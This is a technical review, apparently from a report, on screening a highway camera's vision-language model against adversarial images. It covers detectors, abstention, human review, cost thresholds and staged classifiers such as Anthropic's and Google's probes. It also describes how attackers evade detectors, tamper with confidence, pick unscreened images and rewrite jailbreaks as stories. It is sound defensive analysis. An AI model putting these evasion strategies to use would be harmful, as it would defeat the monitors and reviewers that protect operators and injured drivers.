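*VALD* uses a second model to repair the answer. If the vision encoder's output changes too much across ten altered copies of an image, the VLM describes the original and all ten copies. If the descriptions also disagree, a larger language model, Gemma-3-27B, merges them into one. It receives only the text, with instructions to keep what most descriptions have in common. The table shows how similar the final captions were to captions written by people, on a scale where 1 is the closest match.

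| Images | LLaVA-1.5 alone | LLaVA-1.5 with VALD | Qwen3-VL alone | Qwen3-VL with VALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.722 | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.723 |
| MF-ii attack | 0.268 | 0.716 | 0.534 | 0.711 |
| MixAttack | 0.440 | 0.701 | 0.565 | 0.704 |
| M-Attack | 0.360 | 0.673 | 0.484 | 0.689 |

Across three VLMs, the detector caught 91% to 99.9% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of clean ones. On average, the merging step did not measurably hurt performance on those wrongly flagged images. By comparison, replacing LLaVA's encoder with the hardened FARE encoder lowered the model's score on clean images to 0.672, and the model scored only 0.517 to 0.586 under the same attacks.

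The weakness is speed. Captioning an image normally takes 1.8 seconds. It takes 1.9 seconds if the image passes the first check, and 22.9 if it goes through every stage. If 5% of harmless images go through every stage, the average is about 3 seconds, and that 5% uses almost two fifths of the computing time.

Average similarity can also hide the error that matters most to the highway operator. Gemma is instructed to drop details that appear in only one or a few descriptions, so the merged caption may omit a small crash that is visible in the original frame but lost in the blurred and cropped copies. For this use, it would be safer to send a frame to a person if even one of its descriptions mentions a crash.

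### Abstaining when confidence is low

Abstention means declining to answer, or to act on an answer, when the model's confidence is below a chosen level. Raising that level leaves fewer answers, but a larger share of them should be right. The operator can combine abstention with a detector by requiring more confidence on flagged frames.

Abstention works only if confidence tracks accuracy. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) adds that confidence should fall when the evidence gets worse, for example when a video has fewer frames or a lower resolution. If it doesn't, the threshold offers less protection than it appears to, which could easily happen with a camera's night footage.

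An attacker can also target confidence directly. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, made perturbations of up to 8/255 that changed a VLM's confidence without changing a word of its answer. They used four open VLMs, three sets of questions about pictures and seven measures of confidence, some based on word probabilities and others on hidden states.

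Here, AUROC is the probability that a random correct answer gets more confidence than a random wrong one. It was typically 0.72 to 0.83 on clean images, so confidence was informative but far from perfect. An attacker who had full access to the model and knew which answers were correct pushed AUROC below 0.09 for every combination of model and question set, so wrong answers usually got more confidence than correct ones.

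A real attacker may not know which answers are correct, so Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried a simpler rule on two of the measures, lowering high confidence and raising low confidence. AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46, still worse than guessing.

The researchers set a threshold that let through 10% of wrong answers on clean images. Under attack, the same threshold let through up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously stopped. In one test where half of all answers were wrong, accuracy among the accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%, well below the 50% that accepting every answer would have given.

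Questions with only two possible answers may be especially vulnerable to attack. If a model outputs "no" for both a frame of an empty road and a frame of a crash, only its confidence can separate the two answers. On Gemma-3's answers to yes-or-no questions, one measure's AUROC under attack was 0.044 for pairs with the same answer and 0.295 for pairs with different answers.

Training a more robust confidence measure didn't solve the problem, because the versions that resisted the attack were also less informative. Taking confidence from a separate model helped when the attacker had no access to that model. The reliability of this confidence fell when the attacker could query the model, and collapsed when the attacker had its gradients. An operator who uses a second model as a check should therefore choose one that attackers can't download or query.

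Abstaining also protects the highway operator against only one of its two main risks. Holding an alert avoids sending an ambulance to a crash that an attacker has invented. But if an attacker hides a real crash, the model answers "no" and there is no alert to hold. A flagged "no" therefore has to trigger a further check, or the operator has in effect accepted the attacker's answer. The next frame from the same camera is an easy first check, but someone who controls the feed can alter that frame too. A second camera with a view of the same road would be better evidence.

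### Asking a person

A reviewer could judge whether an image has been attacked or whether the model's answer is true. People are usually bad at spotting attacks. Zhang and colleagues describe perturbed images as nearly identical to harmless ones for human observers, so a reviewer who sees no tampering has learned very little.

The second task is much easier, because a small perturbation that misleads a VLM leaves the scene recognizable to a person. The operator should therefore ask the reviewer whether the road shows an accident, preferably before revealing the model's answer. If the reviewer's answer differs from the model's, the operator can act on the reviewer's and save the frame for investigation.

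Reviewers need to ask different questions about other attacks. A person can see an instruction on a banner and report it as an attack. With a suspected jailbreak, the image may look ordinary, so the reviewer needs to read the model's response and judge whether it is harmful.

Research on VLM defenses offers almost no evidence about how accurate reviewers are or how quickly they tire. The nearest figure comes from Khanmohammadi and colleagues, who used a model to mark answers as correct or incorrect. People then judged 300 of those answers without seeing the model's decisions, and agreed with it on 99.0%. That suggests people can judge short answers about ordinary pictures consistently, but a control-room worker may have to watch hours of dark, compressed footage that contains very few real crashes.

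An operator can measure this locally by mixing archive frames with known answers, including some crashes, into the review queue and tracking reviewers' accuracy over a shift. The archive frames should be as dark and blurry as the flagged ones, or the test will overestimate that accuracy. Where a delay could be fatal, the operator can send the alert immediately and let the reviewer cancel it. That limits the harm from a slow review, but a flagged "no" still has to wait for a reviewer.

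## Setting thresholds and counting the cost of selective scrutiny

Reviewing a frame takes a person's time, and cleaning it or running a second model on it takes computation, so an operator has to decide which frames are worth it. That decision depends partly on how good the detector is and how rare attacks are.

### When scrutiny pays for itself

For a single image, let a be the probability that someone has attacked it, v the probability that such an attack succeeds, and L the loss if it does. Without scrutiny, the expected loss is a·v·L. Scrutiny costs c and prevents a share q of that loss, so it is worthwhile when

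q · a · v · L > c.

An attack detector helps estimate a, because a flag raises the estimated probability of an attack and a clean result lowers it. A vulnerability score helps estimate v. L depends on the stakes. A false "yes" may waste an ambulance trip, while a false "no" may leave an injured driver without help. The cost c should include any harm from scrutinizing clean images, such as a delayed alert or a road sign that cleaning has garbled.

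Suppose that attackers alter one frame in 10,000, a successful attack costs $10,000, a review costs $0.50, and a reviewer prevents 90% of the loss. These figures are invented. The detector flags 92.85% of attacked frames and 5% of harmless ones, the rates that Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured on small photographs with an attack their detector had been trained on. The last two columns give q·a·v·L, the expected saving from reviewing one frame.

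| Detector result | Probability of attack (a) | Saving, typical frame (v = 0.1) | Saving, vulnerable frame (v = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 1 in 10,000 | $0.09 | $0.81 |
| Flagged | 1 in 539 | $1.67 | $15.02 |
| Not flagged | 1 in 133,000 | $0.01 | $0.06 |

Only the vulnerable frames are worth a $0.50 review when the operator has no detector. An operator who has one should review every flagged frame and no others, regardless of how vulnerable the frames are.

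The rule can also set a detector's threshold. The break-even probability of attack is a* = c/(q·v·L), or 1 in 1,800 for a typical frame. By Bayes' theorem, a frame with score s reaches that probability when

(frequency of s among attacked frames) / (frequency of s among harmless frames) > [a*/(1 − a*)] / [a/(1 − a)].

For a typical frame, the right side is about 5.6, so the operator should review frames whose score is at least 5.6 times as common among attacked frames as among harmless ones. For a vulnerable frame it is about 0.6, so a much lower detector score is enough to justify review. Using vulnerability scores this way depends on an accurate estimate of v, and the evidence on such estimates for VLMs is conflicting.

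The rule also uses the same v for flagged and unflagged attacks. If the detector mostly catches strong attacks, which are more likely to succeed, v should be higher for flagged frames.

The rule should also count the model's ordinary mistakes, since reviewers catch those too, so a dark frame may be worth checking even if nobody is attacking. If the control room can review only 200 frames a day, it should rank them by q·a·v·L/c and review the highest-ranked first. If the model reports only 20 crashes a day, a person can check all of those reports without a screen, and the screen is needed only for the far more numerous "no" answers.

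### Why most flagged images are harmless

Suppose 10 of the 100,000 images received in a full day are attacked. The detector flags 95% of attacked images and 1% of harmless ones, and a second check examines the flagged images.

| | Attacked images | Harmless images | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 10 | 99,990 | – |
| Flagged by the detector | 9.3 | 5,000 | 0.19% |
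| Flagged by both checks | 8.8 | 50 | 15% |

The detector catches about nine of the ten attacks, but the operator has to find them among 5,000 false alarms. At 10 seconds per image, reviewing everything the detector flags would take about 14 hours, compared with about 10 minutes for only the images that both checks flag.

Computer security researchers described this problem long before VLMs existed. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect 10 records each, so the base rate is 1 in 50,000. If a detector caught every intrusion, 66% of its alarms would be real at an FPR of about 1 in 100,000, but only about 2% would be real at an FPR of 1 in 1,000. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would still be real at the lower FPR. The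 FPR therefore affects the share of real alarms much more than the detection rate does, and Axelsson concluded that it is what limits intrusion detection.

Axelsson assumed that a security officer would tolerate at most one false alarm for every real one, and called even that very conservative. Studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators would already have lost faith in the device at that rate, but no one had run such experiments in computer security. To meet the one-to-one limit, the image detector would need an FPR of about 1 in 10,800. Demonstrating a rate that low would take roughly 40,000 harmless images with no false alarms, far more than the studies of VLM detectors have used.

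The scrutiny rule sets no such limit. With the invented costs, reviewing flagged frames saves more than it costs, even though only one in 539 is a real attack. But the rule takes q as fixed, and a reviewer who has seen 500 false alarms in a row may stop looking carefully. If q falls from 90% to 25%, the saving on a typical flagged frame falls from $1.67 to $0.46, and the review costs more than it saves. A second check therefore saves reviewers' time and keeps them attentive.

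### When the two checks make the same mistakes

The figure of 50 false alarms assumes that the checks err independently, meaning that the second check is no more likely to wrongly flag a harmless image if the detector has already done so. This is often unrealistic. For example, rain on a lens at night could cause both checks to flag a harmless frame.

The second check's FPR is 1%, so by itself it would flag about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless images. If the detector had already flagged all 1,000 of them, the operator would have 1,000 false alarms instead of 50. If the two sets of errors never overlapped, there would be no false alarms. Independence barely affects the number of attacks caught, which must lie between 8.8 and 9.3 because each check misses less than one attack a day.

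An operator should therefore measure the second check's FPR on harmless images that the detector has flagged. An estimate from random harmless images could be wrong by a factor of 20. Choosing checks that use different evidence also helps, such as a pixel-based detector followed by a view from a second camera.

A good second check also makes it less important to know the base rate, which most operators can only guess. Suppose there is one attack a day instead of 10, and attacks succeed 10.8% of the time on average. Reviewing an image that only the detector has flagged then saves $0.18, less than the review costs. Reviewing an image that both checks have flagged saves about $17. If the checks are independent, those reviews would still pay for themselves even with one attack every 34 days.

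### How little a vulnerable minority can matter

An attacker can gain a lot from knowing which images are vulnerable. *Image Triaging for Budget-Aware Universal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* reports success rates of up to 73–97% on the 1% of frames that its method selects. An operator who protected only that 1% would not prevent most of the harm if attackers chose images at random.

Suppose attacks succeed with probability 0.9 on 1% of images and 0.1 on the rest. The average success rate on random images is

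0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.108, or 10.8%.

If the operator withholds the vulnerable 1% of images from the model, attacks on those images fail, but the other images still contribute 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099, so the overall success rate falls only to 9.9%. This stops one in 12 of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Most successful attacks are on ordinary images, which outnumber vulnerable ones 99 to 1.

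Withholding a share s of the images stops a share s·v_top/v_avg of successful attacks, where v_top is the attack success rate on the withheld images and v_avg is the average rate across all images. Since v_top can't exceed 1, the share of successful attacks stopped can't exceed s/v_avg. With an average success rate of 10.8%, withholding 1% of images could stop no more than 9.3% of successful attacks, even with a perfect score. A score is more useful when successful attacks are rare and concentrated on a few images. If attacks worked on only 1% of images and the score identified exactly those, withholding them would stop every successful attack.

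The next table uses these success rates and the earlier costs to compare ways to spend reviewers' time on the day of 100,000 images. With no reviews, attacks would cost an average of $10,800 a day. The table excludes computing costs and assumes that the detector works equally well on both groups.

| Images reviewed | Number | Review cost | Loss prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | $50,000 | $9,720 | −$40,280 |
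| Random 1% | 1,000 | $500 | $97 | −$403 |
| Most vulnerable 1% | 1,000 | $500 | $810 | $310 |
| Flagged by the detector | 5,009 | $2,504 | $9,025 | $6,521 |
| Flagged by both checks | 59 | $29 | $8,574 | $8,545 |

Reviewing the 1% of images with the highest vulnerability scores prevents more than eight times as much loss as reviewing a random 1%, and it saves more than it costs. But it still leaves over $9,900 of losses, while the detector finds most of the attacks, whichever images they target. The comparison favors the detector because its 92.85% figure applies to a known attack. A detector that missed nearly all of a new attack could do worse than the score. The calculation also changes if attackers deliberately choose vulnerable images.

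Object Texture Intensity (OTI) separates vulnerable images from the rest much less sharply. Its gains over random choice in the most vulnerable 10% of images were 13.39 percentage points for untargeted attacks and 6.79 for targeted ones. Liang and colleagues plot the average success rates without giving numbers, so the averages below are assumptions.

| Attack | Assumed average success rate | Rate in the top 10% | Rate after withholding the top 10% | Successful attacks stopped |
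|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 30% | 43.4% | 25.7% | 14.5% |
| Untargeted | 50% | 63.4% | 43.7% | 12.7% |
| Untargeted | 70% | 83.4% | 61.7% | 11.9% |
| Targeted | 10% | 16.8% | 8.3% | 16.8% |

Withholding a random 10% of images would stop 10% of successful attacks, so OTI is only slightly better than chance. For untargeted attacks, it lowers the overall success rate by 1.3 percentage points more than random withholding would (10% of 13.39), whatever the average success rate. To get this improvement, the operator gives up the model's answers on 10,000 images a day.

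A small difference can still affect a decision that is close to break-even. Suppose reviewing an image costs $0.50. At an average success rate of 50%, reviewing a random image saves $0.45, while reviewing one from OTI's top 10% saves $0.57. This calculation assumes that OTI works as well on road frames and VLMs as it does on classifiers, but the one direct test on a VLM found almost no relationship.

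### Staged screening

The detector and second check in the example form a staged screen, in which a cheap test examines every image and a costly test examines only what the cheap one flags. If the tests cost c₁ and c₂ per image and the cheap one flags a share f, the average cost is

c₁ + f·c₂.

Running the second test on every input costs c₂, so staging the tests costs less whenever the first test clears a share of inputs, 1 − f, greater than c₁/c₂.

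Repairing only the flagged images can save a lot of processing time. The response-profile detector takes 29 milliseconds per image, so one processor could check 100,000 images in about 49 minutes. A caption repair as slow as VALD's, at about 23 seconds per image, would take 26 days on all of them. Repairing only the 5,009 flagged images would take 32 hours, which is still more than a day. For one processor to keep up, the operator would need to flag fewer than about 3,800 images a day.

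The simple condition can give the wrong answer when there are three or more stages. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) shows this with an example about sending questions to different language models. Tier A can settle only 10% of the questions. Tier B can settle a different 80% but passes on the rest, including those A would have settled. Tier C settles whatever reaches it.

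Dropping a tier that fails the condition can raise the average cost. Suppose the tiers cost 1, 2 and 100 per question. A settles 10% of the traffic and costs half as much as B, so it fails the condition. With A, 10% of questions reach the last tier, and the average cost is 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 12.8. Without A, 20% reach it, because B can't settle the questions A would have settled, and the average rises to 2 + 0.2 × 100 = 22. The same could happen with a pixel test, a second model and a human reviewer, if the pixel test seems to add little but is the only automatic stage that can clear grainy night frames. An operator should therefore compare the cost of the whole system with and without each stage.

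Staging also limits detection, because an attack that the first test misses never reaches the second. The first threshold should therefore be low enough to catch nearly all attacks, even if that produces many false alarms for the second test to remove.

### Anthropic's classifiers

The most detailed measurements of staged screening come from systems that screen text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic system that blocks jailbreaks with one classifier for prompts and another for responses. The system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real queries.

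Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) developed it further in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, focusing on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the response together with the prompt. This makes it harder to hide a harmful answer in coded language, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". They then added a smaller classifier as a first stage, and later replaced it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the hidden states the language model has already computed and so adds almost no computation.

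Paid testers tried to break each system. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computation, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
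| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about one fortieth of the computation of the single classifier, but staging accounts for only part of the saving. The first two-stage version reduced computation by a factor of 5.4, while an updated large classifier alone would have reduced it by a factor of three. The first stage of that version used a third as much computation per input as the second, but it examined all the traffic while the second examined about 10%, so it accounted for 77% of the total. The probe removed most of the first stage's computation.

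The improvement in refusals is smaller than the comparison with the original system suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the original system's 0.38%, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of queries. The probe-based system also refused slightly more queries than the two systems before it. Some refused queries may have been harmful, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the rate of false refusals.

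The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the last two systems. Testers found one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and five in 569,000 on the version before it. This difference in rates could easily occur by chance if both were equally robust.

In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of queries to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. These rates are close to those in the worked example, where the detector flags 5% of images and both checks flag 0.06%. A second stage can therefore reduce flags a hundredfold on real traffic, at least for text. The second stage's final score combines the probe's score, weighted 0.55, with the classifier's, weighted 0.45.

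Cunningham and colleagues also looked at whether their classifiers make the same mistakes. The probe and the external classifier ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than two external classifiers did, which helps explain why combining the probe with the external classifier worked well. This comparison used only attacks, but the number of false alarms depends on whether the stages agree about harmless queries, and there is no equivalent measurement for those. They report no tests on images.

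### Google DeepMind's probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds that screens for requests for help with cyberattacks. It accepts a prompt if the probe's score is low, flags it if the score is high, and sends it to a language model only if the score is in between. Anthropic's system instead sends every high-scoring prompt to the second stage. Using two thresholds saves more computation, but the first stage can then cause false alarms by itself, so its high scores have to be very reliable.

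Combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade gave a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The error ranges overlap, so the accuracy gain is uncertain. The cost also seems low for a cascade that reportedly sends 8% of prompts to Flash, which would cost about one twelfth as much as sending all of them if every prompt cost the same. An appendix gives the share as about 3%, which is closer to one fiftieth.

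Kramár and colleagues set thresholds by minimizing a weighted average of error rates. They weight false alarms on ordinary traffic at 50, missed attacks at 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions at 2. They originally weighted missed attacks at 1, but raised the weight because the probes were missing too many. The table shows the results for the kind of probe they selected, without the language model.

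| Test prompts | Error | Weight of 5 for misses | Weight of 1 for misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions | False alarm | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Short attack prompts | Miss | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Miss | 26.25% | 39.38% |
| Known jailbreaks | Miss | 2.41% | 7.67% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Miss | 42.46% | 69.61% |

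Raising the weight roughly halved the misses on short attacks but more than tripled the false alarms on ordinary prompts. Neither setting is correct in general, but the scrutiny rule can turn the weights into costs. With one attack in 10,000 inputs, giving the FPR ten times the weight of the miss rate means counting one missed attack as equal to about 1,000 false alarms. In the highway example, a missed attack costs $972 in preventable losses on average and a false alarm costs $0.50, a ratio of about 1,900, so that operator should accept somewhat more false alarms than that weighting would give.

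Google has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini. The tests covered only text prompts, and Kramár and colleagues write that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt.

The savings depend on a good first stage. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) pairs a small text classifier with a language model about 50 times its size. At one threshold, the cascade sent 43% of prompts to the large model and reached an F1 score of 77.4 out of 100. A stricter threshold raised the score to 81.1 but sent 62% of prompts to the large model. When the small classifier often has low confidence, a cascade saves much less than the Anthropic and Google results suggest.

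### Staged screening with images

Fast first stages also exist for VLMs. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trains linear probes to recognize requests that are harmful only in combination with a picture. For example, asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food but dangerous if the food is spoiled. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe took 0.234 milliseconds, while a separate safety check by the model took 95.82 milliseconds. If the probe sent 5% of requests to that check, screening would take about 5 milliseconds per request on average.

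The probe's accuracy is a bigger problem than its speed. Probes trained on one benchmark reached an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.67 on others. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues point out that changing the threshold won't help if the score no longer ranks dangerous inputs above harmless ones.

They also found that high scores on a single benchmark can be misleading. In three of the five public benchmarks they examined, simple pixel statistics separated safe from unsafe examples with an AUROC of 0.89 to 1.00. A road operator could be similarly misled by testing a detector on attacked frames from one camera and harmless frames from another, since the detector might only be telling the cameras apart.

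*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) introduces ResponseGuard, which reads a request, a response and an optional image in one pass. It was about 150 times faster than a guard that writes out its reasoning first, and slightly better at recognizing harmful responses (F1 of 77.31 against 76.56). The slower guard was better overall at recognizing harmful requests (78.71 against 75.91), mostly because of requests consisting only of an image. On one set of harmful images, the slower guard scored 70.93 out of 100, ResponseGuard scored 65.52, and Llama Guard 3 Vision, which also accepts images, scored 0.48.

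These results suggest using ResponseGuard as a first stage and sending image-only requests to the slower guard. But Na found that the slower guard gives almost no attention to the image when classifying a request, and suspects that the vision encoders limit both designs. If so, the two guards may miss the same images, and the second stage would add less than its extra running time suggests.

Both studies concern harmful content rather than perturbations. A highway operator would need to measure the cost and error rates of a staged screen on footage from its cameras.

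### Testing thresholds on live footage

An operator can estimate the screen's FPR by running it on live footage for a few weeks without acting on its flags. Attacks are so rare that the share of all frames it flags is almost the same as its FPR. In the worked example, the detector flags 5.009% of all frames and 5.000% of harmless ones. The operator doesn't need to know which frames are attacked, and can count flags separately for each camera, hour and type of weather.

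This trial can't measure the detection rate, because it may contain no attacks. To measure it, the operator has to add attacked copies of archive frames, preferably including some made with methods the detector wasn't trained on.

The operator should keep counting flags after deployment. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* warns that a cascade can become a net loss if its first stage gradually settles less of the traffic. On a highway, longer winter nights could raise the share of flagged frames. If it rose from 5% to 10%, the second stage would have twice as much work, and reviewers would probably see more false alarms even if the number of attacks hadn't changed.

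## How attackers can adapt to selective screening

An attacker who knows that an operator screens images can respond by making an attacked image look normal to the detector or by attacking images that the operator doesn't check closely.

### Looking normal to the detector

Detectors usually do worse against attacks designed to evade them. For example, such attacks lowered the response-profile detector's average AUROC by 15 to 20 points. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to expect this.

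Tramèr treats a detector as a classifier that can also reject an image. The detector is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it accepts x and labels it correctly, and if it rejects or correctly labels every altered image within ε of x. Anyone with such a detector can turn it into a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust at distance ε/2.

Suppose ε is 8/255, and an attacker changes a clean picture of a ship, x, by up to 4/255 to produce x̂. The classifier works in two steps:

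1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier uses the detector's label. That label must be "ship", because x̂ is well within 8/255 of x.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within 4/255 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. At least one such image exists, since x is within 4/255 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. Any image the search finds is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from x, so its label must also be "ship".

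The same reasoning applies to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The classifier is impractically slow. With a limit of 4/255, each color value in x̂ has up to nine possible settings. A picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 color values, so the search could cover about 10²⁹³¹ images. Faster searches exist, but they may miss the image being sought.

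This construction produces an unusable classifier, but it needs no extra data, and training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than computation does. Tramèr therefore argues that a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 should surprise us as much as a classifier with 90% at 4/255. At the time, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255.

This gives a quick way to check a published detector. Tramèr adds up its FPR, the share of attacks it misses and the model's error rate on clean images, then subtracts the total from 100%. One CIFAR-10 detector had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. Its developers allowed perturbations with a length of up to 4, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The best known classifier reached only 10% robust accuracy at half that length.

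Of the 14 detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 had results that implied a classifier far better than any known. Most of their developers had tested only fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several of the detectors with stronger attacks. Testing an attack that targets the detector isn't always enough. The developers of the detector in the example ran such a test and reported good results on handwritten digits for perturbations of length 8.9. That is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest picture of a different digit, so a competent attacker could have reduced the detector's accuracy to chance.

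Many studies of VLM detectors report only AUROC, which isn't enough for this check.

### Why detectors are still useful

Tramèr's result concerns the worst attack within a distance limit. An attacker who reuses a published tool, or doesn't know which detector the operator runs, may never find that attack. A detector that catches 90% of these attackers' attempts is worth having even if an expert could evade it.

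Rejecting images also helps somewhat against the worst attack. Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε, so rejection can double the perturbation a system withstands. Results for certified defenses, which come with a mathematical proof that no attack within the limit can succeed, closely match this. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier reached 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and an efficient certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

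The proof doesn't cover a sticker or banner in the scene, because it requires a measure of size under which two changes of size ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual measure for a patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, doesn't have this property, because two small patches in opposite corners don't combine into one patch of twice the size.

The result also applies only to detectors that use the received image alone. A second camera viewing the same road provides evidence that a perturbation in the first camera's feed can't change.

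### Testing against informed attackers

A defense can look strong against a fixed set of attacks but fail against attacks adapted to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections in text. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. Against two of the defenses, a fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

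Nasr and colleagues argue that a test should assume an attacker who knows how the defense works, adapts to it and has plenty of computing power. If a cluster of processors could break a defense in a day, they don't consider the amount of computation required to be real protection. They also recommend human testers. The more than 500 participants in their contest found successful attacks in every scenario, including those where the fixed attacks had all failed.

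Their experiments didn't include images, and there appears to be no equivalent standard for VLM image detectors, but some of the advice should carry over. Nasr and colleagues note that simple automated attacks break image classifier defenses far more effectively than people can, while people still regularly outperform automated attacks on language models. A detector of pixel perturbations therefore mainly needs strong automated tests, but one that looks for written instructions probably needs human testers as well.

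The most useful result for an operator would be how often an attack both passes the detector and achieves its goal. If 40 of 100 attacked frames pass the detector and 50 mislead the VLM, but only 10 do both, the attacker succeeds 10% of the time. AUROC under evasion doesn't show this rate because it measures only detection, and an attack that looks more normal may also be less effective.

### Moving to images that nobody checks

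An attacker can also avoid scrutiny by choosing different images. In the earlier example, attacks succeeded with probability 0.9 on the most vulnerable 1% of images and 0.1 on the rest. Protecting that 1% makes little difference if attackers choose images at random, but it matters much more if they choose the most vulnerable ones.

Suppose that scrutiny catches 90% of the attacks it examines, and the operator checks a randomly chosen share s of the vulnerable images. An attack on a vulnerable image then succeeds with probability

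0.9 × (1 − 0.9s).

This equals 0.1, the success rate on ordinary images, when s is about 0.988. The table shows the effect on a day with 100,000 images, 1,000 of them vulnerable.

| Vulnerable images checked | Success on a vulnerable image | Success on an ordinary image | Attacker's best rate | Average for random targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10.8% |
| 500 | 49.5% | 10% | 49.5% | 10.4% |
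| 900 | 17.1% | 10% | 17.1% | 10.1% |
| 988 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10.0% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 10% | 10% | 10.0% |

Checking about 99% of the vulnerable images lowers the attacker's best success rate from 90% to 10%, while the average success rate against random targets falls by less than one percentage point. With ten attacks a day and the invented costs used earlier, the expected loss from attackers who choose their targets falls from $90,000 to $10,000, and the reviews cost less than $500.

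Checking the last 12 vulnerable images doesn't help, because the attacker can succeed just as often with ordinary ones. To lower the attacker's best success rate even to 9%, the operator would have to check all the vulnerable images and 11% of the ordinary ones, or about 11,000 more images a day.

The calculation assumes that the attacker can choose among all the images. An attacker who wants to fake a crash may be able to wait for an easy frame, but hiding a particular crash requires attacking the frames that show it. In the second case, the operator's checks help only if they cover those frames.

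It also assumes that the scores are right. How much a small scoring error helps an attacker depends on what the attacker knows. If the score misses 50 of the 1,000 vulnerable images and the attacker can tell which ones, the best success rate is 90% again. If the attacker knows which images are vulnerable but not which ones the score missed, the rate is about 13%.

Finally, the score has to survive the perturbation, so scores from clean archive frames are safer than scores from live ones.

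### Why some checks should be random

If the operator always skips the same 12 vulnerable images, such as those from one camera, an attacker who learns this can succeed 90% of the time. If software picks the 12 at random, an attacker who knows the policy still won't know which images will be skipped.

The operator also needs to check a random sample of the images that the screen rates as safe, since nothing else would reveal that attackers have switched to using them. Suppose ten attacks a day use such images and the operator checks 1% of those images at random. If each check has a 90% chance of recognizing an attack, the operator has about a 9% chance of catching at least one attack on a given day, but a 93% chance over 30 days. Checks at this rate would stop very few attacks, but they would probably reveal within a month that the screen is missing some.

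### The square-root rule

An operator must decide how to divide checks between high-risk and low-risk images. Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, studied a similar problem with people. In the model, one person in a population is the target, and pᵢ is the known probability that it is person i. Each check falls on person i with probability qᵢ. The search is memoryless: the searcher keeps no record of earlier checks, so the same innocent traveler may face a check on every trip.

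If person i is the target, finding them takes 1/qᵢ checks on average. The expected number of checks is therefore

sum over all people of pᵢ / qᵢ,

which is smallest when qᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ. A person with 100 times the risk should get 10 times the checks.

Suppose there are 110 travelers, and ten of them are each 100 times as likely to be the target as any of the other 100. The table gives the average number of checks needed.

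| Rule | If the target is high-risk | If the target is low-risk | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal checks | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| In proportion to risk | 11 | 1,100 | 110 |
| In proportion to the square root of risk | 20 | 200 | 36 |
| Highest risk first, with no repeats | 5.5 | 60.5 | 10.5 |

Checking people in proportion to their risk does no better than ignoring risk, because the searcher keeps checking the same ten people and takes a very long time to find a low-risk target. The square-root rule is three times as fast. A searcher who can keep records does even better by working down the list.

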